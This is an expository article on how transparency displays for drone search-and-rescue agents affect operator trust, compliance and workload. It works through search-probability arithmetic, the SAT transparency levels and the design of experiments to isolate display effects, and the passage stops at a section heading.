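# Agent transparency in human-drone search and rescue: effects on operator trust, compliance and workload

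## Drones, agents and operators in a search mission

Search and rescue teams fly drones, small uncrewed aircraft with ordinary or heat-sensing cameras, to look for missing people over ground that is slow or dangerous to cross on foot. In more automated missions, software estimates where the person may be, plans the flights and flags objects in the video. Researchers call such software an agent if it perceives, plans or recommends with some independence. A human operator supervises the agents and decides whether to act on their output. Agent transparency concerns what the display shows the operator about an agent's actions, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. Researchers study it because it may change how much operators trust the agents, how often they follow the agents' recommendations and how hard they have to work.

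Search teams work under time pressure. Wang (2023) cites an estimate that the chances of finding a missing person, and of that person surviving, drop significantly after the first 51 hours of a mission. Wang's Virginia Tech dissertation, *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, tests displays in a simulated wilderness search.

### One search, from the first call

Wang divides a wilderness search for a missing person into investigation, containment and search. During the investigation, planners profile the person and mark reference points on the map. The point last seen is where a witness last saw the person. The last known point, or last known position, is where someone found a verifiable clue, such as the person's name in a hut's visitor book. Planners also choose an initial planning point, which stays the same throughout the mission even if new clues shift the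 last known point.

Containment keeps the search area from growing. Planners estimate the farthest the missing walker could have gone and post people where they would see her pass, such as at a road crossing. Meanwhile, small teams use quick methods such as blowing whistles, calling her name, shining lights, and checking the trails and streams that a lost walker might follow.

If that fails, planners begin the slow part of the search. They divide the map into segments along ridges, streams and other features that searchers can recognise on the ground. Wang gives 40 acres (about 16 hectares) as the typical size, which one ground team can cover within four hours. There are usually too few teams to search every segment at once, so someone has to decide the order. In this case, the planners send a ground team into a wooded ravine, where branches would hide the hiker from the air, and a drone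 to Segment 7, an open hillside with scattered trees.

A flight-planning agent proposes the drone's route. The simplest route is a set of parallel lines, like the track of a lawn mower. More elaborate planners base the route on where the missing person is likely to have gone. Wang reports a 2021 simulation study by Heintzman and colleagues in which a planner of this type had a lower risk of missing the person than either lawn-mower flights or drones that pilots flew by hand above the ground searchers.

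During a drone search for a hiker, an object-detection agent draws a box around a warm shape under a tree. The shape could be the hiker, a deer, or a boulder still warm from the day. The operator can bring the drone lower for a second look, send the nearest ground team, or let the drone continue. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) separates detection, which is perceiving signs of an object, from recognition, which is working out what the object is. Electronic sensors of the 1990s did almost no recognition, so a person had to look at each detected object. Today's detection agents can add a label such as "person" and a confidence score, but the operator still has to decide whether the label is right.

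The planners update the plan whether or not the search finds anything. A glove under the tree would move the last known point. If nothing turns up on the hillside, she is less likely to be there, and the planners rank the segments again.

### Where to look first

Ranking the segments requires a probability of area for each one, which is the estimated chance that the missing person is there. Lost-person models estimate this probability from past cases, terrain and elapsed time, though simpler models leave out terrain, elapsed time or both.

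The ring model is the most common. It uses circles around the initial planning point to mark the distances within which searchers found 25, 50, 75 and 95 percent of the people in comparable past cases. According to Wang, the distance tables draw on more than 145,000 searches worldwide, with separate tables for different kinds of people and activities. The rings don't account for terrain, so a cliff and a meadow at the same distance count equally. The watershed model divides the map along ridgelines and numbers the resulting areas outwards from the planning point. Neither map changes over time. Wang cites a 2016 comparison by Sava and colleagues in which the watershed model alone did worst and the two models together did best.

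A newer kind of model simulates the lost person's walk. Many simulated hikers set out from the last known point, and at each stage the program randomly picks a movement from the ways lost people are known to behave on that terrain. The share of simulated hikers in a segment at a given hour is that segment's probability of area. The literature calls this an agent-based model, where "agent" means the simulated hiker, not the software that advises the operator. The resulting map is more precise in space and time, but Wang points out that the added complexity also requires more trust from its users. Very few operators could check a simulation during a search, whereas anyone can check a ring with a ruler.

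A drone can search the right place and still miss a person, even when it passes straight over her. The probability of detection is the chance that a search of the segment would find the person if she is there. It depends on the sensor, the flying height, the spacing of the flight lines, the weather and the vegetation. Planners can estimate it from field trials. *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* describes trials on land that measured detection probabilities for volunteer searchers, but a drone with a detection agent would need its own trials.

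The chance that a search succeeds is the product of the two:

probability of success = probability of area × probability of detection

The Coast Guard document calls the first factor "probability of containment." The mathematics dates from the 1940s and, according to *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, entered the US national rescue manual in 1959.

Suppose the lost-person model gives Segment 7, a hillside, a probability of area of 0.18, and the planned flight has a probability of detection of 0.70. The flight's chance of finding the hiker is then 0.18 × 0.70 = 0.126, or about one in eight. An adjacent wooded segment might have a higher probability of area, 0.25, but a probability of detection from the air of only 0.40, which gives a chance of 0.10. If the two flights take equally long, the drone should search the hillside, even though the hiker is more likely to be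 in the wood.

If the flight finds nothing, the Coast Guard's rule is to multiply the old probability of area by the chance of having missed her, which gives 0.18 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.054. Dividing this by 1 − 0.126, the chance that the flight would fail, gives a probability of about 0.062 that she is on the hillside, given that the drone did not find her. The same division raises the figure for every other segment. If she stays where she is, a second identical flight would add only 0.054 × 0.70, or about 0.038, to the overall chance of success, so the drone would be more useful elsewhere.

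These calculations depend on the map. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) gives examples in which the best plan for the planners' map is not the best plan in reality. The paper also proves that the true chance of detection under such a plan approaches one as search time goes to infinity, but a rescue team has limited time. If the true probability for Segment 7 were 0.05, the first flight would have had a 0.035 chance of success, and the calculation would not have revealed the error.

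### Three outputs to accept or reject

The operator in this search has to judge a search map, a flight plan and a detection. Any of them can be wrong, and the operator can err by accepting a bad one or rejecting a good one.

A bad search map causes the most widespread harm because every later step depends on it. According to Wang, a map can be wrong because the model lacks inputs for extreme weather or a new trail, because there are fewer past cases for children than for adults, or because current models cannot use what the family knows about where the person meant to go. An operator who accepts a bad map sends drones and people to the wrong places, while one who rejects a good map relies on a hunch and may search unlikely segments first. Wang warns that either mistake can slow a search or even be fatal, and argues that experts should adjust the map using what they know about the case.

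The harm from a bad flight plan is easier to overlook. Suppose the route leaves the far side of a ridge out of the camera's view, so the probability of detection is 0.40 but is logged as 0.70. The flight is less likely to find the hiker, and the planners then mark Segment 7 down to 0.054 instead of the correct 0.108, so they will be slow to search it again. Rejecting a good plan usually does less harm. The operator has to draw a new route or fly by hand, which uses battery and takes attention away from the video.

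Rejecting a true detection is worse than accepting a false one. A team sent up a hillside to check a false detection loses perhaps an hour and finds a boulder, but when an operator rejects a true detection, a hiker is left under a tree and her segment is recorded as searched.

The probability of detection depends partly on the operator's judgement, because the Coast Guard document defines an object as detected only once someone has also identified it. If the agent flags a person in the segment with probability 0.875 and the operator accepts a correct flag with probability 0.80, the probability of detection is the product, 0.70, as in the example. If a string of false alarms has made the operator dismissive, so that they accept only half of the correct flags, the probability of detection falls to about 0.44. The chance of success in Segment 7 then drops from 0.126 to 0.079, even though the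 drone and software are the same.

### Trust, compliance, workload and situation awareness

Experiments on agent transparency describe the operator's side of this with a handful of terms, which everyday speech tends to run together.

Trust is the operator's attitude that the agent will help achieve the goal when the outcome is uncertain. For example, an operator trusts the detection agent when they expect it to spot the hiker in failing light and therefore turn to the radio for a minute.

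An operator can trust an agent too much or too little. Calibrated trust matches how well the agent performs in the current situation. A detection agent's reliability, meaning how often its output is correct, might be nine in ten over open snow and five in ten over forest. An operator with calibrated trust relies on the agent over snow and checks every flag over forest. Wang links poor calibration to both overreliance and disuse, in which people leave a helpful agent idle because they expect too little of it.

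Compliance means acting as the agent recommends, whether or not the recommendation is right. If the agent's search map ranks Segment 7 first and the operator sends the drone there, the operator has complied, even if the missing hiker is elsewhere. A high rate of compliance is therefore desirable only when the agent is mostly right.

Workload is the mental and physical demand that a task places on the operator. It is light when the operator watches one video feed over a meadow and heavy when they must handle three feeds, a radio call and two competing flight plans at once. An extra panel that explains the plans could reduce the workload or add to it.

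Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. For example, an operator notices that the drone's battery is at 30 percent, understands that it must fly home against the wind, and predicts that it will have to turn back before finishing the segment.

Whether an operator complies with an agent depends on more than trust. Suppose an operator has come to trust a flight planner over months of use, and a missing hiker's brother phones to say that she had talked about seeing a lake to the north. The operator may send the drone to the lake against the planner's advice and trust the planner as much as before, because the call provided information the planner lacks. An operator may also believe that a detection agent is wrong most of the time and still send the drone down to check every flag, because a check takes two minutes and missing the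 hiker could be fatal. A tired operator may follow a doubtful plan because there is no time to make a better one. Experiments therefore need to ask operators about their trust and separately record what they do.

### Rescue drones in 2026

Drones are now ordinary rescue equipment in some countries. In Norway, volunteers fly them in almost all search and rescue operations, and the Red Cross took part in nearly 1,500 searches with drones in 2025 (Trong-Johansen and Huse, 2026, *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg*). Often a drone does only a small part of the work. One September evening in Minnesota, a drone located two lost hunters about half a mile from the road, and searchers and all-terrain vehicles then led them out through thick woods (Strandberg, 2026, *Drone Locates Lost Hunters Near Hibbing*). Sometimes rescuers find the person by other means. In July, helicopters and drones searched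 for an 83-year-old man near the Grand Canyon, but a phone signal led rescuers to him, and about 20 people then carried him for more than a mile (ABC11, 2026, *Hiker, 83, found safe after going missing near Grand Canyon National Park*).

The number of people per aircraft is starting to change. Wang, citing work from 2007, wrote that a single search drone needs at least a pilot and a sensor operator. In a Canadian demonstration in May 2026, one mission commander directed an autonomous aeroplane that searched for a simulated missing person and an autonomous helicopter that then practised the evacuation. Ryan (2026), in *Autonomous Cessna 150, Helicopter Team Up in Rescue Test*, notes that both aircraft carried safety pilots and that the drones in the exercise were virtual.

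American practice has moved further, mostly in police work. Under the standard US rules for small drones, a pilot needs a waiver to fly several at once. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) has granted such waivers to individual applicants, and in March 2026 it set up a streamlined process for public safety organisations. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (Player and Stoltz, 2026), an announcement from the drone maker Skydio, lists 12 police departments and sheriff's offices that may now have one pilot oversee up to four drones, after earlier approvals for the Las Vegas police and a New York power utility. A general rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS) was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

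These waivers mainly serve emergency calls in towns, where a second drone can relieve one that is low on battery. A long search over forest is a different task, but the regulator's main worry would still apply. Player and Stoltz write that applicants must explain how one pilot can supervise several aircraft without reducing safety. They treat this as a question about workload and answer it with a list of features: one map showing every drone, a live video view for each, automatic routing, and single-click commands that pause the whole fleet or bring it home. They give no measurements of pilots' workload, and DroneXL (2026) adds that the announcement did not include the conditions of the individual waivers.

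## Deciding what each transparency level shows

To test whether a display helps the operator judge a flight plan, experimenters first have to decide exactly what it will show. Many start from the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida proposed for work with autonomous agents. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) sort information about an agent into three levels. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and plans to do. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered, such as a no-fly zone. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, including the chance of success and any uncertainty about the prediction.

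### Where the levels come from

The transparency levels follow Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Her 1988 definition still opens the situation awareness chapter of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). Level 1 information should help the operator perceive what the agent is doing, level 2 should help them understand why, and level 3 should help them predict the result.

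The SAT levels only partly parallel Endsley's. Endsley's levels describe what a person knows about the whole situation, whereas the SAT levels describe information about the agent. An operator can read all the information about the drone and still not notice fog coming up the valley. The SAT levels also need not build on one another as Endsley's do. Chen and colleagues give the example of an operator short of time, who may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome (levels 1 and 3). A later paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes the levels as independent. But the experiments it reviews that used all three levels added them in order, so none tested levels 1 and 3 without level 2.

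Uncertainty was originally part of level 3. In some later experiments it became a separate step, "U", added after the predictions. But uncertainty can apply at all three levels, since an agent's position, the map behind its reasoning and its forecast can all be uncertain. In one of these experiments, participants monitored a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for soldiers. The U display put halos around the icons for what the robot had sensed nearby, which is level 1 information. A specification therefore has to state what the uncertainty is about.

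Designers have to settle other borderline cases themselves. Chen and colleagues list an agent's history of past performance under both level 2 and level 3. The robotic mule's level 1 display included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which another designer might have put in level 2. Participants in two studies that both "used level 2" may therefore have seen different information.

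### The text for Segment 7

Suppose the flight-planning agent recommends searching Segment 7, the open hillside with scattered trees, from a low altitude of 40 metres. It compares all the flights the battery allows by dividing each one's chance of success by its duration. The low flight has the same chance of success as before, 0.126 (0.18 × 0.70), and takes 24 minutes, which gives about 0.0053 per minute. From 80 metres, the drone would cover the hillside in 18 minutes, but the probability of detection would drop to 0.45, reducing the chance of success to 0.081, or 0.0045 per minute. A flight over the neighbouring wood has a 0.10 chance of success and takes 24 minutes, or about 0.0042 per minute, so the agent ranks the low flight over Segment 7 first.

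The display could present this recommendation as follows:

| Level | Display text |
|---|---|
| 1: action and plan | "Recommended: Drone 1 searches Segment 7 at 40 m above the ground, in parallel lines. Drone 1 is at base, battery 96%." |
| 2: reasoning | "Reason: of the flights the battery allows, this one has the best chance per minute of finding the hiker. A flight at 80 m would be shorter but would miss more." |
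| 3: predicted outcome | "Expected: 24 minutes, landing with 35% battery. Chance of finding the hiker: 13 in 100." |
| Uncertainty about the level 3 prediction | "The chance of finding the hiker could be anywhere from 9 to 14 in 100. The tree map is from 2022 and may be wrong." |

The flight time is at level 3 because it is a prediction. Chen and colleagues also put the time needed to complete the objectives at level 3, for a planner that directs several uncrewed vehicles. The battery reading at base is level 1 and the expected reading at landing is level 3. The range of 9 to 14 comes from varying the probability of detection between 0.50 and 0.80.

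Levels 2 and 3 are harder to separate. The agent chose this flight for its predicted result, so any honest reason has to refer to a prediction. The text above mentions the "best chance" at level 2 but doesn't give the figure until level 3. This is a compromise, and another designer could reasonably divide the levels differently.

### Information about the team

In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons (2013) defines transparency more broadly, proposing six "models", or bodies of information that a robotic system should convey. Four concern the robot and its surroundings. The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and general rules of behaviour, and the task model covers its goals, progress, capabilities and errors. The analytical model covers how the robot reaches decisions, and the environment model covers terrain, weather and time limits.

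Lyons illustrates the task model with a search mission in which a robot hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense if the operator knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but suggests a fault if the operator believes it is returning to base. The task model is close to SAT level 1, and the analytical model is close to level 2. Lyons has no separate model for predictions. Lyons does want the system to warn that its sensors are less reliable over mountains or from higher up, but places this information in the task and environment models.

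The other two models concern the human. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much the robot may do without approval. The human state model covers what the system has detected about the operator's workload, emotions and fatigue. In the Segment 7 example, a teamwork line might read "Drone 1 flies the route and returns by itself. You review detections." A human state line might read "Your workload appears high. Drone 1 can hover while you catch up."

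Neither line fits the original SAT model. The 2018 revision drew on Lyons to add teamwork, and it also made communication two-way, so that the operator can change a constraint and the agent can replan. Such lines could be very useful to someone supervising four drones, but they add another kind of information, so an experiment on levels 1 to 3 should leave them out or show them to every participant.

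Lyons also argues that some of this information belongs in training. The planner's rule, the best chance per minute, is the same for every flight, so operators could learn it before the mission. Trained operators would then learn little from the level 2 line, but a new volunteer would need it. Two studies with identical on-screen text could get different results because only one taught the rule beforehand, so the specification should cover the training as well as the screen.

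### Transparency and explanation

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) defines transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it. "Drone 1 searches Segment 7 at 40 m" discloses a plan, and the reason line clarifies it. A prediction can do either. "Chance of finding the hiker: 13 in 100" only discloses information, but adding why the chance is so low would clarify it.

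Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, distinguishes transparency from explainable AI mainly by time. Transparency covers what the system is doing now and what comes next, while explainable AI mostly deals with past actions and helps people build a mental model of how the system works. Verhagen would therefore call the reason for a planned flight an explanation, but Endsley could include it in a transparent display. If the display later adds "Drone 1 turned back after 15 minutes because of a headwind", both would call that an explanation.

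SAT studies count reasons as level 2 transparency, so much of what they test is explanation in Verhagen's sense. For an experiment, the timing of a reason matters more than whether it is called transparency or explanation, because a reason shown with the recommendation can change whether the operator approves the flight, while one shown after landing can only affect later decisions.

### The display or the operator's understanding

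Researchers also disagree about whether transparency is a property of the display or of the user's understanding. Chen and colleagues define it as a quality of the interface. The nine definitions Wang lists include both views. Among them, Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) treat transparency as a design principle that the interface should make the automation's goals, activities and effects directly observable, while Sinha and colleagues (2002) define it as the user's understanding of why a system made a particular recommendation. Wang also places it in the user, defining transparency as people's subjective feelings and understanding of the agent, which they get from what they can see and interpret. Some interface designers use the word for a screen so unobtrusive that the user doesn't notice it, which is nearly the opposite of showing more about the agent.

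Experimenters who define transparency as a property of the display can check each screen against its specification before the study, then assign displays to participants at random. A reliable difference in trust between the groups is then an effect of the display. If experimenters instead define transparency as the operator's understanding, they have to measure it. If the operators who report understanding the planner best also report trusting it most, their understanding may have produced the trust, but operators who already trust the planner may also rate its clarity more generously.

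The same change can make a display more transparent by one definition and less transparent by the other. For example, adding a list of the 30 flights that the agent rejected makes the display more transparent by the first definition, but less transparent by the second if operators can no longer find the reason for the low altitude. Wang, following Stohl and colleagues (2016), calls this the transparency paradox. It is a paradox only if "transparency" refers to both the information on the screen and the operator's understanding.

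Ratings of understanding are also weak because people can feel sure of something they have misread. An operator might report that the planner is perfectly clear while wrongly believing that it always searches the most likely segment first. Verhagen avoids some of the confusion by using "transparency" and "explainability" for what the system does, and "interpretability" and "understandability" for what the user knows.

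It is also safer to separate designed transparency from perceived transparency in an experiment. The designers set the transparency level, and the operators report how transparent the agent seems to them. The experiment can then test whether a higher level increases perceived transparency. Questions with right and wrong answers can separately test whether the operators' understanding is correct.

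### More kinds, more detail or a different form

Even researchers who agree that transparency is a property of the display can mean different things by "more transparency". They may add another kind of information, such as showing the level 2 reason as well as the level 1 plan, show one kind in more detail, or present the same information in a different visual form.

The predicted chance of success can illustrate a change in detail:

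- **Less detail:** "Chance of finding the hiker: 13 in 100."
- **More detail:** "Chance of finding the hiker: 13 in 100. Upper slope 6, middle slope 5, lower slope 2."

Both versions are level 3 predictions, and the second only divides the total by place. Showing "18% × 70% = 13%" adds level 2 information rather than just more detail, because it reveals how the agent arrived at the figure.

A designer could change only the form by printing the three slope figures on the matching parts of the map instead of in a sentence. Shading the slopes from pale to dark would also mostly change the form, though the operator could no longer read the exact numbers. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, treat choosing the form as a separate task, as important as choosing the information. They describe an experiment by Finger and Bisantz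 (2002) in which people judged whether an icon represented something hostile or friendly. Some displays showed uncertainty by degrading the icon, and others added a numerical probability. People did better with the degraded icon alone.

The wording of a probability can matter as well. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but written as odds it is a rise from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues advise designers of military displays to show the chance of success rather than failure, because people decide differently when they think in terms of losses. For Segment 7, "87 in 100 chance of finding nothing" is the same prediction as "13 in 100 chance of finding the hiker", but the first wording might lead an operator to turn down the best flight available.

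Results from one of these changes do not transfer to the others because each helps or hinders the operator in a different way. The reason line explains why the drone should search the hillside when the hiker is more likely to be in the wood. The level 1 plan does not explain this, and neither does splitting 13 into 6, 5 and 2. The slope figures help if only 12 minutes of daylight remain and the operator has to choose which slope to search. Putting those figures on the map may help the operator find them faster, but it gives no new grounds for accepting the flight. So a finding that reasons raise compliance is no basis for expecting slope figures to do the same, nor is a finding that finer figures slow operators down an argument against showing reasons.

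The kind of information an agent gives can also affect trust. Wang cites a driving simulation by Koo and colleagues (2015) in which a car braked by itself to avoid obstacles. Drivers trusted the car more when it gave the reason for braking and less when it described how it was acting. They trusted it least when it did both.

Studies that vary only the level of detail are rare. Wang found perhaps one before her own, a 2014 study by T. Chen and colleagues on software that routed drones through hazardous areas. It compared three displays. The first showed a general status for each subsystem, the second showed how the subsystem was functioning, and the third showed raw data on the components. The second display produced the lowest workload, and situation awareness did not differ between displays.

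### How a specification goes wrong

The most common fault is a level that adds several things at once. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, had pairs of students move objects with nine small robots. Their "transparency modes" differed in where the information appeared: nowhere, over the robots in the centre of the screen, in panels at the edges, or in both places. But the edge panels also had features the central display lacked, such as a log of the other operator's last three actions and a way to reserve an object. Participants gave the edge panels the highest overall trust ratings, but the experiment cannot show whether this was because of their position or their content.

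A single added phrase can cause the same trouble. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a convoy simulation in which an agent recommended route changes. One group saw a reason such as "Dense Fog ahead", while another saw "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". The "1 hour" referred to when the agent had received the information, but a participant could easily have taken it to mean how long the fog would last. In one of the two experiments, the longer message removed the benefit of giving a reason. This may be due more to the ambiguous wording than to the amount of reasoning the agent showed.

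The uncertainty text for Segment 7 has this fault too. It adds a range, 9 to 14 in 100, and a cause, the old tree map. If operators approve fewer flights after reading it, the designers will not know which part led to the drop. They could test the two sentences separately, and the cause might be more useful than the range. Cha and colleagues report that, in a study by Stowers and colleagues, marking an outcome as uncertain helped even without a figure, especially when the display could give the reason.

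A specification can also supply reasons that do not match the agent's computation. Suppose the level 2 line read "Segment 7 is where the hiker is most likely to be." This is plausible but false, because the wood has a probability of area of 0.25 against 0.18 for the hillside. An operator who believed the line and then looked at the map would think the planner had made a mistake, and might reject the best flight. Verhagen cites Rosenfeld and Richardson's requirement that an interpretation of an algorithm use logic similar to the algorithm's own to count as transparent.

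False reasons also hinder the operator's attempts to correct the agent. The SAT researchers expect that operators who see the agent's constraints at level 2 will be able to tell it to ignore one that does not matter. Suppose the display lists the battery as the reason for excluding a distant segment, when the agent actually excluded it because of a no-fly zone. The operator fits a fresh battery, but the agent still excludes the segment, and the search has lost time.

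Designers can test a stated reason by changing the inputs. If thinner trees raised the probability of detection in the wood from 0.40 to 0.55, the wood's chance of success would be 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375, higher than the hillside's 0.126 for a flight of the same length. A planner that follows the stated rule should then recommend the wood. A planner that always chose the most likely segment would have recommended the wood before the change.

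Confidence figures need a separate check. "13 in 100" is accurate if about 13 of every 100 flights with that figure find the person. Real searches are too few and too varied to establish this, but designers can test the probability of detection used to calculate the figure by placing heated dummies on similar ground. Suppose the probability of 0.70 came from trials over open grass, and among scattered trees the drone finds only 40 of every 100 dummies. The chance of success for Segment 7 is then 0.18 × 0.40 = 0.072, or about 7 in 100, which is below the displayed range of 9 to 14. The flight's chance per minute falls to 0.003. If the figures for the wood are right, the agent should have sent the drone there, so the error made the recommendation and the reason wrong as well as the forecast.

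An operator who read this display carefully and trusted it would approve the wrong flight. Chen and colleagues expect a transparent display to lower trust in an unreliable agent, but it cannot do so if its figures don't show the unreliability. An average over all terrain could still be too low for grass and too high for trees. The same applies to the score a detection agent gives a warm shape. Designers should group past detections by score and terrain, count how many in each group were people, and correct the scores before testing whether operators trust them appropriately.

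## Setting up a test that isolates transparency

Experimenters can attribute a change in trust or workload to a display only if they changed nothing else. The agent's autonomy, its accuracy and the actions available to the operator all have to stay the same.

In a hypothetical test, 36 operators supervise a flight-planning agent in a simulated wilderness search. Each operator completes four missions, each with a different display. The agent makes 20 recommendations per mission, and 15 are right. Display A shows only the recommended flight. B adds the reason, C adds the predicted outcome instead, and D adds both. Display C therefore shows levels 1 and 3 of the SAT model without level 2, the combination missing from the earlier experiments.

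### The mission and the available actions

In the invented test, the operator either approves each recommended flight or picks an alternative shown on the same screen. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five early transparency experiments, three of which gave people a similar choice between two plans.

Operators also need a second task, because without one they have time to read any amount of text. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, had people steer a simulated rescue robot towards a victim. For 30 seconds in each run, the participants also had to judge whether pairs of rotated objects matched. This task came at a random time so that nobody could learn when to expect it. In the invented test, the second task is handling radio messages.

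The drone's flights must be the same for every display. In her second wilderness search experiment, Wang kept the drone's path the same regardless of what the screen showed about the drone. But her missions ran for seven to nine rounds depending on whether the operator identified the target, so some operators had more rounds with the agent than others. Fixing the number of recommendations at 20 avoids this.

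Adding a button along with the new information would also spoil the comparison. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, showed 33 people videos of a ground vehicle carrying supplies, with a drone scouting about ten seconds ahead. The vehicle made every decision in one mission, while in the other it stopped and asked the participant to either let it continue or take over from it. People felt more responsible when they had the choice (3.85 against 2.94 on a seven-point scale), but they rated the system as less reliable (4.66 against 5.15), although both missions used the same two scenarios. If display B came with a new "take over" button, any change in trust could come from the button rather than the added information.

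### Autonomy changes trust and workload by itself

Designers often improve the display and the automation in the same release. Experiments that varied how much the agents did, but not how well they explained it, show why a test of transparency must keep the automation constant.

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, simulated a military reconnaissance mission in which one person supervised four drones looking for soldiers. The drones found the soldiers in every condition, but their part in labelling them as friendly, neutral or enemy grew in four steps:

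- **Manual:** the operator chose every label.
- **Advice:** the drone suggested a label, and the operator still had to select one.
- **Consent:** the drone selected the label, and the operator confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the drone confirmed the label itself, and the operator could change it afterwards.

Average workload on a 100-point scale was 61.2 in the manual condition, 60.8 with advice, 54.0 with consent and 52.6 with veto. The drones gave no reasons in any condition, so transparency in the SAT sense cannot explain the drop. Trust ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers treated taking photographs by hand as a sign of distrust, and operators did this most in the advice condition. The wording may have contributed, since a drone "thinks" a soldier is an enemy in the advice messages but has "marked" him as one in the consent messages. The researchers suggest that "thinks"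 made people wonder why the drone thought so.

Trust did change in *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (Nam, Li and colleagues, 2018), in which 20 people supervised 32 simulated robots searching for hidden targets. On a scale from −10 to +10, trust averaged 5.09 when people steered the robots, 4.01 when control passed back and forth, and 2.57 when the robots steered themselves, which was also when workload was lowest. The researchers think people disliked being shut out of the decisions. But the robots also found fewer targets on their own (55.6 out of 100, against 74.3 under human steering), so the lower trust may have been justified by the worse results. Trust from moment to moment hardly followed the number of targets found, which makes the loss of control a somewhat better explanation, though the experiment cannot separate the two.

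The most recent of these studies also most closely resembles a rescue. In *To Swarm or Not to Swarm*, Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of directing 20 drones in a simulated search at sea. Operators had a substantially lower workload and found more objects when they assigned areas to the whole group than when they set each drone's route. Workload with a combined interface fell in between, partly because operators had to keep deciding which method to use.

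A new display introduced alongside more automation could therefore appear to reduce workload by eight or nine points even if the information on it did not reduce workload at all. In the hypothetical test, the agent only makes recommendations, and the operator must approve every flight before it starts.

### Planning the agent's mistakes

If the agent were always right, an operator who approved all 20 flights without reading anything would get a perfect score, and a display that encouraged blind approval would look as good as one that improved judgement. If five recommendations are wrong, the same operator makes only 15 correct decisions. Another operator who approves 13 of the 15 right recommendations and rejects four of the five wrong ones makes 17 correct decisions while complying less often.

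A recommendation is right if the flight it proposes has the best chance per minute of finding the hiker, given the true terrain and the drone's true condition. Experimenters know both because they built the simulation. They can't judge a recommendation by whether the drone finds the hiker, because even the best flight available, like the low one over Segment 7, will usually find nothing.

The operator must also be able to discover the agent's mistakes. Suppose a ground team radios that young trees now cover a slope, and the agent, using an old map, recommends a high flight over it. The operator with display B reads that the agent chose the height because the ground is open, and can see that this contradicts the radio message. The operator with display A hears the same message but has to guess whether the agent took the trees into account. The reason could add nothing if the mistake were already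 obvious on display A, and operators could only catch the mistake by luck if no display let them discover it.

The number of mistakes to plan is a compromise between fine measurement and a reliable agent. Rebensky and colleagues set reliability at about 92 percent, citing earlier work reporting that people stop using automation that is right less than 70 percent of the time. Each mission then contained only two wrong labels, so an operator could correct only none, half or all of them. Five mistakes give a finer measure, but the agent is then right only 75 percent of the time, and operators may treat it more warily than they would a planner that is wrong once in 50 flights.

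The mistakes also have to be equally hard to spot in each mission and come at similar points. Nam and colleagues cite earlier findings that trust builds over a run of successes and drops sharply after a failure. A mission that ended with two mistakes could therefore get lower ratings than one that began with them. When several drones take part, the drones that make the mistakes should also change from mission to mission. Rebensky and colleagues did this so that no single drone was always the worst. They also told all participants in advance that the drones would be right about 90 percent of the time. Experimenters can disclose reliability or withhold it, but they should do the same for every display.

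### One display per operator, or all four

Experimenters can give each operator one display and compare separate groups (a between-operator design), or have each operator use every display (a within-operator design). The within-operator design needs far fewer people because it compares each operator with themselves. Some people report high workload whatever is on the screen, and these personal differences can hide the effect of the display in a comparison between groups.

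Suppose workload ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 15 points between operators, and each person's ratings for two displays correlate at 0.6. The change in a person's rating from one display to the other then has a variance of 2 × 15² × (1 − 0.6) = 180, and so a standard deviation of 13.4 points. With 36 operators, the standard error of the average change is 13.4 / √36, or about 2.2 points. If the experimenters instead split the 36 into four groups of nine, one per display, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 15 × √(2/9), or about 7.1 points. They would need 90 people per display, 360 in all, to match the precision of having every operator use every display.

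The within-operator design has two weaknesses, learning and carry-over. Chiou and colleagues trained their 20 participants for 20 to 25 minutes and required them to complete an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision before starting. The participants then repeated the same mission five times and were still improving at the end, after about an hour and a quarter. In a comparison of displays, the one used last would have had the most practised operators.

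Carry-over is harder to deal with because it can be one-sided. An operator who learns from display B how the planner chooses its flights still knows this when using display A, so A seems clearer than it would to a newcomer. An operator who starts with A learns nothing comparable to carry over to B. This shrinks the measured difference between the displays and makes the reason line look less useful than it is. Chiou and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a robot-steering study by Poncela and colleagues, where people who began with the complex tasks showed no further learning on the simple ones, while people who began with the simple tasks were still learning on the complex ones.

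The invented test reduces this carry-over by teaching everyone the planner's rule before the first mission. The reason line then has to give facts about the particular flight, such as trees that would hide a hiker from 80 metres. As a result, the test measures only whether reasons help operators who already know the rule. The experimenters can also compare the first missions alone, before any carry-over, but with nine operators per display they would detect only a large difference. Separate groups are worth the extra recruitment if the aim is to find out whether a display teaches newcomers how the agent works. When displays differ only in how much detail they show, less carries over, and the within-operator design is usually better.

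### Rotating displays and scenarios

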